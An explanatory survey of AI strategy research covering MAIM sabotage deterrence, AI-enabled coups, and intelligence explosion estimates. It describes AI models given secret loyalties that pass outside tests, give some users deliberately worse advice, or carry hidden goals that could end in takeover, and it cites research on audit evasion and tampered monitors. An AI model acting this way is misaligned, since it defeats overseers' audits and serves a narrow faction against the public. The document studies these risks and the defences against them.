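Liability has a similar weakness. A court can hold a company responsible if it failed to take reasonable care, and can sometimes make several careless parties share the cost of a harm. But suppose two petrol stations buy pricing software from different firms, and the two programs learn to keep prices high. If neither the stations nor the developers intended this or could reasonably have expected it, drivers would pay more and might have nobody to sue.

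## March 2025: CAIS's proposal for deterrence between states

No higher authority governs great powers racing to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that these rivals deter each other. If one state tried to dominate the rest through AI, the others would threaten to sabotage its project before it succeeded. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which either superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

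This was a new approach for CAIS. In 2023, Hendrycks had described how competition erodes human control, and his most ambitious remedy was for companies and states to cooperate closely enough to end that competition. By 2025, he assumed that the United States and China would keep competing, and he looked for a balance that both could accept. In the earlier race models, a state that fell behind could gamble, wait or accept defeat. MAIM adds the option of sabotaging the leader's AI project. The CAIS Action Fund, CAIS's lobbying affiliate, published a statement urging policymakers to implement the strategy.

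All three authors had business ties that bear on the proposal. Hendrycks advised Scale AI and Musk's xAI. Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, later chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, and has invested in AI and military drones. Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and software to the US Defense Department. A few months after the paper appeared, he moved to Meta to lead its work on superintelligence. Companies like these could gain from the strategy's call for more American drones and military AI. They benefit less clearly from its case for deterrence, since a company that builds giant data centres has little to gain from a doctrine that makes those centres targets.

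### Three parts

The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. The nonproliferation measures target terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium, by licensing exports, tracking where the chips go and stopping smugglers. Developers would protect model weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. As Bernardi and colleagues had argued in 2024, such controls weaken as a capability gets cheaper, so they work best on the newest systems.

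Competitiveness covers economic and military strength. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from Taiwan, which China might blockade or invade, so the strategy calls for the United States to make more of its own. It also recommends a secure supply of drones, laws on who is responsible for the actions of AI agents, and easier immigration for AI scientists.

Deterrence is the most original part of the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected an American crash AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project because China would notice and respond. They also rejected leaving developers unrestricted, and they thought a moratorium would fail if nobody could enforce it.

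These parts can conflict. Tighter security around model weights keeps out both terrorists and the foreign spies whose reports might reassure a nervous rival. MAIM protects states only from one another, so it would not stop someone from using AI to seize power inside one of them.

### How MAIM would work

Whoever had sole access to superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that cancel out everyone else's nuclear forces. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that no rival could rely on promises not to use such weapons. They thought the most likely route to such a lead was an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A recursion would alarm even the developer's allies, because the developer might lose control of the result. Adam Khoja works at CAIS, and the essay appeared in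 AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and CAIS funds.

A rival would respond in steps, each giving the developer a chance to back down. It would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to missiles, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

For the threat to deter anyone, the rival has to meet four conditions:

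- It finds out about the project in time to act.
- It can stop the project, or delay it for long enough to matter.
- It prefers stopping the project to waiting, even after allowing for retaliation.
- It shares with the developer an understanding of what would trigger an attack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a longer list of seven conditions in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The paper gives David Abecassis's own views rather than the institute's. Three of its conditions have no counterpart in the list above: the developer must be unable to reach the dangerous result without crossing the red line, the threatened loss must outweigh what the developer hopes to gain, and the developer's leaders must respond to incentives.

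Hendrycks and colleagues presented MAIM as a description of the existing situation as well as a recommendation. In their view, sabotage was already easy enough that the AI superpowers were in this standoff whether they wanted to be or not. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's post about the strategy, disliked how it repeatedly presented outcomes its authors wanted as inevitable. Abecassis asked why, if the description was right, there were no visible threats or sabotage beyond export controls. One possible answer is that neither government yet believed superintelligence was close, which would make MAIM a forecast rather than a description.

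### When sabotage is worth the risk

The rival's decision can be written as a comparison of expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that a project will let its owner dominate if nobody interferes, and *L* the loss to the rival if that happens. Sabotage prevents the loss with probability *q*. It also carries a probability *r* of war, which would cost *W*, and a certain cost *C*, such as the loss of hacking tools that work only once. Sabotage beats waiting if:

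*q* × *p* × *L* > *r* × *W* + *C*

This formula and the figures below are illustrative and do not come from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Suppose the rival would lose 100 from being dominated and 150 from war, and that sabotage works 70% of the time, leads to war 10% of the time and always brings a loss of 3. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 150 + 3 = 18. The table compares a rival that can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI project with one that cannot.

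| | Clear view (stable) | Poor view (unstable) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's estimate of *p* for a bid for dominance | 40% | 30% |
| Rival's estimate of *p* for an ordinary project | 5% | 30% |
| Expected benefit of sabotaging a bid | 28 | 21 |
| Expected benefit of sabotaging an ordinary project | 3.5 | 21 |
| Expected cost of sabotage | 18 | 18 |
| Rival's best choice | Sabotage only a bid | Sabotage both |

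With these numbers, the rival attacks whenever it estimates *p* to be above 18/70, or about 26%, regardless of the red line its diplomats announce.

The developer can make a similar calculation. Suppose it values dominance at 100 and also loses 150 in a war. If the rival can see clearly what the developer is doing, it will sabotage a bid for dominance. The bid then has a 12% chance of success (0.3 × 0.4), which is worth 12, but the risk of war subtracts 15, leaving −3. An ordinary project, which the rival would leave alone, has a 5% chance of leading to dominance and is worth 5, so the developer chooses the ordinary project.

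If the rival can't see the developer's project clearly, the developer gains nothing from restraint. When the rival attacks, an ordinary project is worth −13.5 to the developer and a bid is worth −3. If the rival did not attack, an ordinary project would be worth 5 and a bid 40. So the developer races whatever the rival does, like the courier firm that speeds. The rival can work this out, which gives it still more reason to attack.

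*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* objects that MAIM never settles into an equilibrium. This is too strong, because both examples have an equilibrium, as does any game with finitely many players and choices if players may choose at random. But when states have a poor view of each other's AI projects, the equilibrium consists of racing and sabotage. The post's warning about miscalculation fits that case well.

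The clear-view example also depends on the fear of war. Without that risk, a bid would be worth 12 to the developer and an ordinary project only 5, so the developer would race even though it fully expected sabotage. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) for the research institute RAND, made essentially the same point, that a state loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Abecassis concluded that MAIM would have to threaten broader punishment as well as damage to the project, and that this would make MAIM much more dangerous.

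Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race whatever the consequences. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also choose less risky methods if rivals tied their threats specifically to recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. This is a good argument that MAIM would slow a determined state, but it weakens the claim that MAIM would deter one.

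### Seeing the red line

Abecassis thought MAIM's main flaw was its lack of clear red lines that outsiders can monitor. Hendrycks had given thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as an example of such a line. Abecassis thought that was the latest point at which anyone could react, and that a recursion might be over before a foreign government noticed it. A developer could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Rivals couldn't easily draw the line earlier, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually also better at AI research, and even its developers often can't predict what it will be able to do.

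Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. They also denied that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals, they noted, have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Courts, too, apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". But a power outage is obvious, whereas a foreign government might not know that a recursion had begun, and being vague about the response would not help it find out.

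MAIM's effectiveness also depends on the speed of a recursion. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. That would require the recursion to be fast compared with the gap between the rivals. If the gap is six months and a recursion takes two years, the follower can start its own long before the leader finishes. If it takes six weeks, the leader may pull too far ahead to catch, but the follower has little time to detect the recursion, agree on a response and escalate in steps. MAIM works best at speeds in between, and nobody knows how fast a real recursion would be.

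Automation since then has been quick but gradual. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. The rise makes a recursion easier to take seriously, as Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to do. It also supports Abecassis's worry about small steps, because moving from 26% to 40% would hardly justify an attack on a data centre, and a foreign spy would struggle to measure it.

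Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that inspections would eventually help, and that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis called this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get them. Hendrycks and Khoja's partial solution was to start with espionage and add inspections later, since intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI. That could work if spies see enough at first, but labs that follow the strategy's own advice on security would be harder to spy on.

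### Stopping a project

Abecassis also doubted that a rival that detected a project could stop it. Developers watch training closely and keep saved copies, so they can return to the last good version after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips can be spread over many sites, with different hardware and different owners, and an operator who notices an attack can turn off the power. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace.

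A rival's cyberattacks may therefore achieve less than the lower rungs of the ladder require. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) found that publicly known cyber operations had largely fallen short of strategic expectations. Sulmeyer expected AI to change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. AI could presumably also help defenders find intruders, so its net effect on *q* is unclear.

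Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the most advanced AI depends on data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, on labs with lax security, and on fragile chip supply chains. Protecting all of these would take enough time and effort to slow the developer down. Events have confirmed part of this. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. But these were commercial sites within easy reach of a country already at war. Hitting data centres inside the United States or China would be harder and a far greater escalation.

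Destroying chips may also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's computing power would triple in a year, from 100 units to 300. If an attack destroys 90 of the first 100 units but leaves the supply of new chips alone, the country still adds 200 and ends the year with 210. That is 30% less than it would have had without the attack, and puts it only about four months behind.

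*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* presents a more detailed model of such attacks, with forecasts of chip production and software improvements.

| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing computing power | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the losses |
| Destroy chip factories | Peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Destroy both | Not much more delay at the peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
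| Destroy both, then 90% of new computing power every month | Much longer delay, at the price of a continuing war |

The modeled delay is roughly one to five years, but no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. An attacker would have to hit several dozen targets. The defender could recover much of the lost time by giving most of its surviving computing power to its leading developer. In some cases, an attack on chip factories alone would frighten the government into doing this and leave that developer with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. Timing is also a problem, because the best time to attack is before there is much evidence that an attack is necessary.

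The model counts only destroyed computing power, so it is of little use for judging sanctions or cyberattacks on research. It also assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate, although investors might hesitate to pay for another data centre after losing one to a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja could accept a limited delay, because they wanted MAIM to last only for some years, until states had a more stable arrangement. But the delay would help China less than its rival, because China has only 9% of the world's computing power in the model by the time of an attack and would have little chance of catching up in three years. China would also lose some of its own supply if it attacked the factories that make the chips it imports or smuggles in.

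In the earlier example, if dispersed hardware and quick rebuilding cut *q* from 70% to 40%, the rival's threshold for attacking rises from about 26% to 45%. The rival would then no longer attack a bid with a 40% chance of success. Wildeford pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI models can be stolen, which gives a state that is close behind an alternative to waiting or attacking.

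### The danger of war

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and worried that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for total dominance was the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They added that the risk of a mistaken attack comes from the race, not from MAIM. They expected that a lack of agreed steps and channels of communication would lead to something worse, such as preventive war by a country like Russia that had no hope of keeping up.

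Agreed steps would make attacks less chaotic if states were going to attack anyway, but if most governments would never have considered bombing a data centre, a doctrine of preparing for it could add to the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expected such attacks to become easier to justify as attitudes shifted, which suggests that the doctrine would influence what states are willing to do.

They also said that sabotage could deter even if nobody knew who was behind it. That is true of a developer who expects its project to fail. But they wanted early attacks to serve as a warning, and an attack can't do that if it looks like an accident. An attacker that claims responsibility gives the warning but takes on more risk of retaliation.

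An attack could also draw in other countries, because military computing may run on data centres in neutral states. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that attacks on such centres could spread a conflict well beyond the original fighting.

Hendrycks and Khoja advised states against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation, but military planners may be unwilling to leave data centres exposed for the sake of stability. After the Iranian attacks, the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* treated large AI sites as important ground to defend. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed a rival strategy of deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient to attack. In terms of the formula, this would lower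 *q* until sabotage was not worth trying. But resilience would protect a bid for dominance just as well as a peaceful project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, another of RAND's original critics, favoured combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Reassurance is meant to lower *p*, the rival's estimate of the danger, and needs much the same transparency as MAIM.

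Hendrycks and Khoja thought that threats would eventually push states towards such transparency. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. The American announcement calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can use it to discuss what would count as a dangerous project. The dialogue is only weak evidence that deterrence leads to cooperation, because AI agents had been breaking into other people's systems that summer, which was reason enough to talk.

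## April 2025: Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. Deterrence between states would not stop a president, a general or the head of an AI company from seizing power at home. Forethought published the report, but Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner and GovAI's Markus Anderljung were among those who commented on it.

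Davidson and colleagues argued that every ruler depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, but that a ruler with enough advanced AI would need hardly anyone's consent. The AI they considered would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could also operate robots in place of soldiers and labourers.

By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker. Davidson and colleagues thought the upper end more plausible. The calculation is too rough to give a precise figure, but even the low end could give one person a staff of a million tireless experts.

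### Coups as coordination games

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explained ordinary military coups with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight their own countrymen, so in a crisis most try to end up on the winning side by doing what they expect the others to do. A government that every soldier dislikes can survive while they expect one another to defend it, but it can fall in a morning if that expectation changes.

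This is why plotters capture radio stations. They broadcast a claim modest enough to sound true, for example that the senior generals support them, and they occupy a few important buildings. The claim becomes more convincing if nobody contradicts it. Plotters may also call the top commanders together, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way against a majority that would have resisted if its members had known each other's views.

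An example with invented numbers shows how much an officer's expectation of a coup's success matters. Suppose she loses 10 points if she ends up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and another 4 if she joins the coup, because it offends her conscience. If she thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, she expects to lose 10*p* by staying loyal and 4 + 10(1 − *p*) by joining. Joining becomes the smaller expected loss once *p* exceeds 70%. An army made up entirely of such officers would carry out a coup that all of them opposed if each thought its chance of success was above 70%. If she lost 10 or more points for offending her conscience, she would never join. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

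AI could change this game in two ways. First, weapons that obey one person would follow orders without moral objections or regard for what others will do. Davidson thought that control of 10% of an automated army might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Training military AI to stay out of politics would therefore not be enough, because a coup could succeed if most of the army stood aside. Second, plotters could use AI to raise human officers' estimates of *p*, for example by telling them all that the coup has already succeeded.

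Coup leaders also need people to cooperate after they seize power. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back. Strikes would put much less pressure on a ruler who could replace the strikers with machines.

### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues named three things that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely. One is that AI systems in government and the armed forces might be openly loyal to a single leader. Leaders have real authority, so a demand for obedience can sound reasonable. It is also hard to say what an AI should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal, and an AI that refuses too often is less useful. In a war or a pandemic, few people would insist on settling such questions before deploying the systems.

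Another risk is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues compared such a system with a spy. A foreign government might try to create one, but the executives of an AI company are best placed to do it. In 2025, they would have struggled to do it unnoticed in a prominent model, because they would have needed skilled people who might reveal the plan. If AI systems did the company's research, an executive could do without those people. One generation of secretly loyal AI could then pass the loyalty on to its successors, including systems that the armed forces later buy.

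The last is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues expected fewer companies to compete at the frontier, because training costs were rising and a government might merge the leading projects for security. A company whose AI improved itself could also leave its rivals far behind. Access could narrow within a company too, because employees need powerful models to do research, but once AI does the research, only a few senior people may keep unrestricted access. In April 2025, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do.

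Each of these makes the others more likely. AI systems that openly obey a chief executive can build secretly loyal successors. A president with the best AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army. A secretly loyal AI can give one person its best work and everyone else deliberately worse advice, so that person has exclusive access to its full abilities even when many people use the same model.

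### Three routes to power

The table shows one route to a coup for each likely instigator. The steps come from Davidson and colleagues' scenarios and from the interview, but the choice of which safeguard fails is partly an interpretation.

| Instigator | Step | Safeguard that fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Head of state** | During a crisis with a foreign rival, the army rushes autonomous weapons into service | Slow and careful testing |
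| | The president insists that they obey the commander-in-chief | Laws written for human soldiers |
| | He ignores the courts, and machines clear away the protesters | Soldiers' refusal to follow illegal orders |
| | AI replaces the officials who object | Civil servants' discretion and whistleblowing |
| **Military officers** | Most of the armed forces come to rely on one AI adviser | Independent sources of advice |
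| | A few officers turn restricted hacking tools on the adviser | Monitoring of who uses the tools |
| | The adviser tells all personnel that the coup has broad support | Officers' knowledge of what their colleagues think |
| | The plotters occupy government buildings | The expectation that others will resist |
| **Head of an AI company** | Obedient AI systems replace the company's researchers | Employees who might notice or object |
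| | They give the next generation a secret loyalty | Internal review |
| | The new models pass outside tests | Auditors with enough skill and access |
| | The armed forces use weapons that those models designed | A choice of independent suppliers |

A head of state can carry out almost every step of an AI-enabled coup in public. Davidson thought a robot army loyal to the president would violate the intention of the American constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids one. This route doesn't require a brilliant AI strategist, because the advantage of commanding an obedient army is obvious. It also has the best historical precedent. Davidson cited Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades before an elected leader removed the limits on his power.

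The officers' route needs the least automation, because the soldiers are still human and AI only changes what they believe. It may also be the easiest to block, since a second adviser from another company, or a secure way for commanders to talk to one another, would make the false message much less convincing.

The company's route could fail at the most points. Someone might keep a copy of the model and discover its secret loyalty years later with a better test. The armed forces would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and the loyalty would have to survive in enough of them while contractors and counter-intelligence officers looked for flaws. Davidson conceded that this might be too difficult. An executive could instead try to seize power without the army. In one of the report's scenarios, a company far ahead of its rivals builds factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business,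 then converts them to produce tiny drones when the government tries to break it up. That plan depends on an enormous technological lead and on nobody having inspected the factories.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up".

### Who would have to act

Davidson and colleagues proposed rules for the use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to keep several parties strong enough to object.

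| | Rules | Enforcement | Keeping others strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI developers** | Publish rules under which AI follows the law and refuses to help with coups, and write them into government contracts | Audit models for secret loyalties, and protect them even from senior executives | Disclose what models can do and who uses them, and share access |
| **Governments** | Forbid partisan use of government AI, and divide control of military AI | Require the developers' safeguards by law or contract | Give the legislature as well as the executive oversight of developers |
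| **Independent groups** | Draft the rules and contracts | Improve methods of detection | Build agreement that nobody should take power this way |

They had several more specific rules in mind:

- No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through many human officers, or need approval from several senior ones.
- AI systems should refuse to help anyone get round a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty.
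- Armed forces should develop their weapons with AI from several independent projects.
- Autonomous weapons should have a simple off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. More speculatively, they should never fire on the country's own citizens.

The rule about independent projects may offer much less protection if suppliers share a source of risk. If each of two suppliers had a 5% chance of delivering disloyal systems, and the risks were independent, the chance that both would do so would be only 0.25%. If both had used the same company's AI to design their weapons, that chance could be close to 5%.

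"Follow the law" is a hard rule for an AI to apply, because somebody has to interpret the law in a crisis. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people have too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee can stage the coup. If it interprets the text itself, it may accept a loophole that nobody foresaw. Davidson and colleagues had no complete answer and recommended testing AI on as many strange cases as possible before relying on it.

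Filan raised a different problem with law-abiding AI. The United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and an automated army might make any later break of that kind impossible, even a justified one. Davidson agreed that this was a real drawback. He pointed out that no design is neutral, since an automated army must do something when a region tries to secede, and its builders will have decided its response in advance.

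Davidson and colleagues wanted independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it, as well as converse with the finished model. They also recommended that different human teams control different stages of development, and that several people keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that they can detect later changes. Davidson later suggested that developers also deposit a copy of each model in a secure place. Executives would have more reason to hesitate before tampering with a model if they knew that auditors could examine the stored copy with better tests in five years.

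A leader bent on taking power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues answered that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their access. They also expected that many would-be rulers would take power if it were easy but would not work for years to make it easy. Finally, they argued that even powerful people should want protection while they do not know who will have the chance to seize power. That argument weakens once someone can see that the chance will be theirs, which is a reason to set up the safeguards early.

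### Objections

A person who uses AI to seize power may end up handing that power to the AI. Anyone who plans a coup without human helpers has to trust AI systems with the weapons and has few people left to check on them. If those systems have hidden goals of their own, the plotter has given them much of what they need to take power themselves. Filan hoped this risk would deter executives, because someone who has just built a secret loyalty into an AI should wonder whether it has another. Even a 5% chance might seem too high to someone who already has a comfortable life.

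Davidson was not convinced, because an executive could have better private tests than any outside auditor, and a company that had already decided to release a model despite some risk would not necessarily think a secret loyalty made it riskier. But he accepted that a plotter would have to spread the AI faster than competitors spread theirs, and that a real fear of losing control would discourage this. The danger of AI takeover may therefore prevent some coups, but only if the plotters recognise it. Davidson and colleagues had already acknowledged the possibility that plotters who don't recognise the danger could seize power and then lose it to the AI.

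Most of the safeguards help against both dangers. An audit for hidden goals, for example, is useful whoever put them there. The main conflict is over whether a country should merge its AI projects. A single project could end the race between domestic companies and guard its models better, but it would leave no rival with the skill to check it. Davidson preferred several regulated projects, but he thought a carefully designed single project could be safer than the existing situation, in which he saw very few limits on companies or the executive.

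Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly and have good reasons to keep machines away from weapons. Davidson and colleagues expected AI researchers to improve weapons so quickly that a cautious army would fear defeat by a less cautious one. They added that a coup does not need a fully automated army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions. Adoption so far fits the officers' route better than the president's. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a 2026 summary of work by Joe Kwon and colleagues, AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help select targets. These uses fall far short of replacing soldiers, but they could lead an army to depend on an AI adviser.

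Sharing powerful AI widely enough to prevent a coup could also give terrorists access to it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended different treatment for different capabilities.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First those who protect critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and auditors |
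| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, otherwise all main parties and other trusted groups |

They considered access for a single person or small group the worst choice in every case. Even so, the delay before a capability spreads affects the two dangers in opposite ways. A short delay, which worried Toner and other advocates of adaptation, helps here because it limits how long anyone can have exclusive access. It would no longer help if an automated company could gain a decisive lead within those few months.

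Filan also asked why everyone else would not use their own AI to resist. Davidson replied that under exclusive access, their AI would be too weak. If the army's machines obeyed the president, opponents might have excellent AI but could not install it in the government's robots, and its advice would carry no legal authority. Competition between AI companies therefore protects against a coup only if the military and government use AI from competing companies. Davidson suggested, for example, that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down.

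### Detection research and the AI models of 2026

Researchers have since tried to make the secret loyalty scenario testable. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with open loyalties but that hidden ones require technical defences. Its summary defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody deliberately caused and that users, operators and auditors do not know about.

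The best-known example may not meet that definition. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. The case is evidence that a widely used model can favour one person, but weaker evidence that anyone can hide such a preference for long.

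In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning a model rarely reveals a narrow secret loyalty and that checking its training data works better. This supports the demand for auditors with deep access. Kwon and colleagues warned that someone with enough control over a company's systems could also tamper with the monitors, so they advised governments to get their testing tools from a different source than the AI they test. They wanted developers to apply strict access controls to executives too.

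In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) was more optimistic about the defence, concluding that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. Banerjee argued that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions held at the same time, the first being the ability to train a model to be loyal at all.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a tentative research note, considers how to stop people from corrupting a model's training data to give it a secret loyalty. According to the note, such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. Claude is doing a growing share of Anthropic's research, which suggests that AI is moving towards that point.

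Much of this research extends Forethought's argument rather than testing it independently. Kwon previously worked on threat modelling with Forethought and on AI governance with GovAI, according to *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, is more directly relevant to exclusive access. In 2026, Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. This is close to what Davidson and colleagues had recommended for hacking. But a private company decided which organisations to trust, with no agreed public criteria, and its own staff also had access, so the decision that reduced the danger from outsiders also concentrated a powerful capability among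 insiders.

Mythos alone does not make the report's most dramatic hacking scenario possible, because that scenario also requires an army with many autonomous weapons. A more modest use of hacking would fit Singh's theory. A small group that could shut down its opponents' communications for a few hours would stop them from contradicting its claim to have won, and would need far fewer people than holding every radio station requires.

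## 2025 to 2026: Forethought on which outcomes could become permanent

Forethought studies several outcomes that could become permanent together, because it thinks AGI could force many lasting decisions within a few years and then let the winners keep what they had won. Past dictators rarely settled anything for long because they died, lost wars or fell out with their generals. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. An AI-enabled coup could be permanent if its leaders could also stop anyone from reversing it. A treaty between great powers, or the results of a race to claim resources in space, might last just as long.

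### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People would still think at their usual speed, so it would be like living through the real century awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

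The argument rests on how much faster AI research effort could grow than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measured AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could do the same work. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. The number of AI "researchers" could therefore grow 25-fold a year, even if the models never got smarter. That 2,400% increase is 600 times the human rate.

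Such growth can't last indefinitely, because training runs will reach the limits of electricity supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore estimated how much AI research effort would grow in the decade after it first equalled human research effort.

| | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No growth | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
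| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| **Total AI research effort** | **10 million-fold** | **100 trillion-fold** |

The aggressive case depends on AI speeding up its own improvement without more hardware, which Forethought thought was about as likely as not. An objection from the commenter Serhat was about this feedback loop, so it does not affect the conservative case.

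Progress grows more slowly than research effort because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require a 600-fold increase in total research effort.

That number is sensitive to how well researchers can work in parallel. In a standard growth model, technology grows at a rate proportional to *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*, where *R* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology so far. The exponent *β* measures how quickly discoveries get harder. The exponent *λ* measures duplication: at 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and at 0.5, only 41% more. If research effort and technology have grown steadily until now, with effort rising 4% a year, the growth rate *r* that fits a century into a decade satisfies:

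(0.04/*r*) × (e^(10*λr*) − 1) = e^(4*λ*) − 1

The other exponent cancels out. These results are illustrative and do not come from Forethought.

| *λ* | Increase in research effort needed over the decade |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 900-fold |
| 0.5 | About 27,000-fold |
| 0.25 | About 32 million-fold |

The conservative case easily meets the first two requirements but not the last. The argument can therefore hold despite a large slowdown in AI, but it fails if extra thinking is a poor substitute for time. For example, adding a million scientists would not shorten a three-year drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising their requirement only tenfold.

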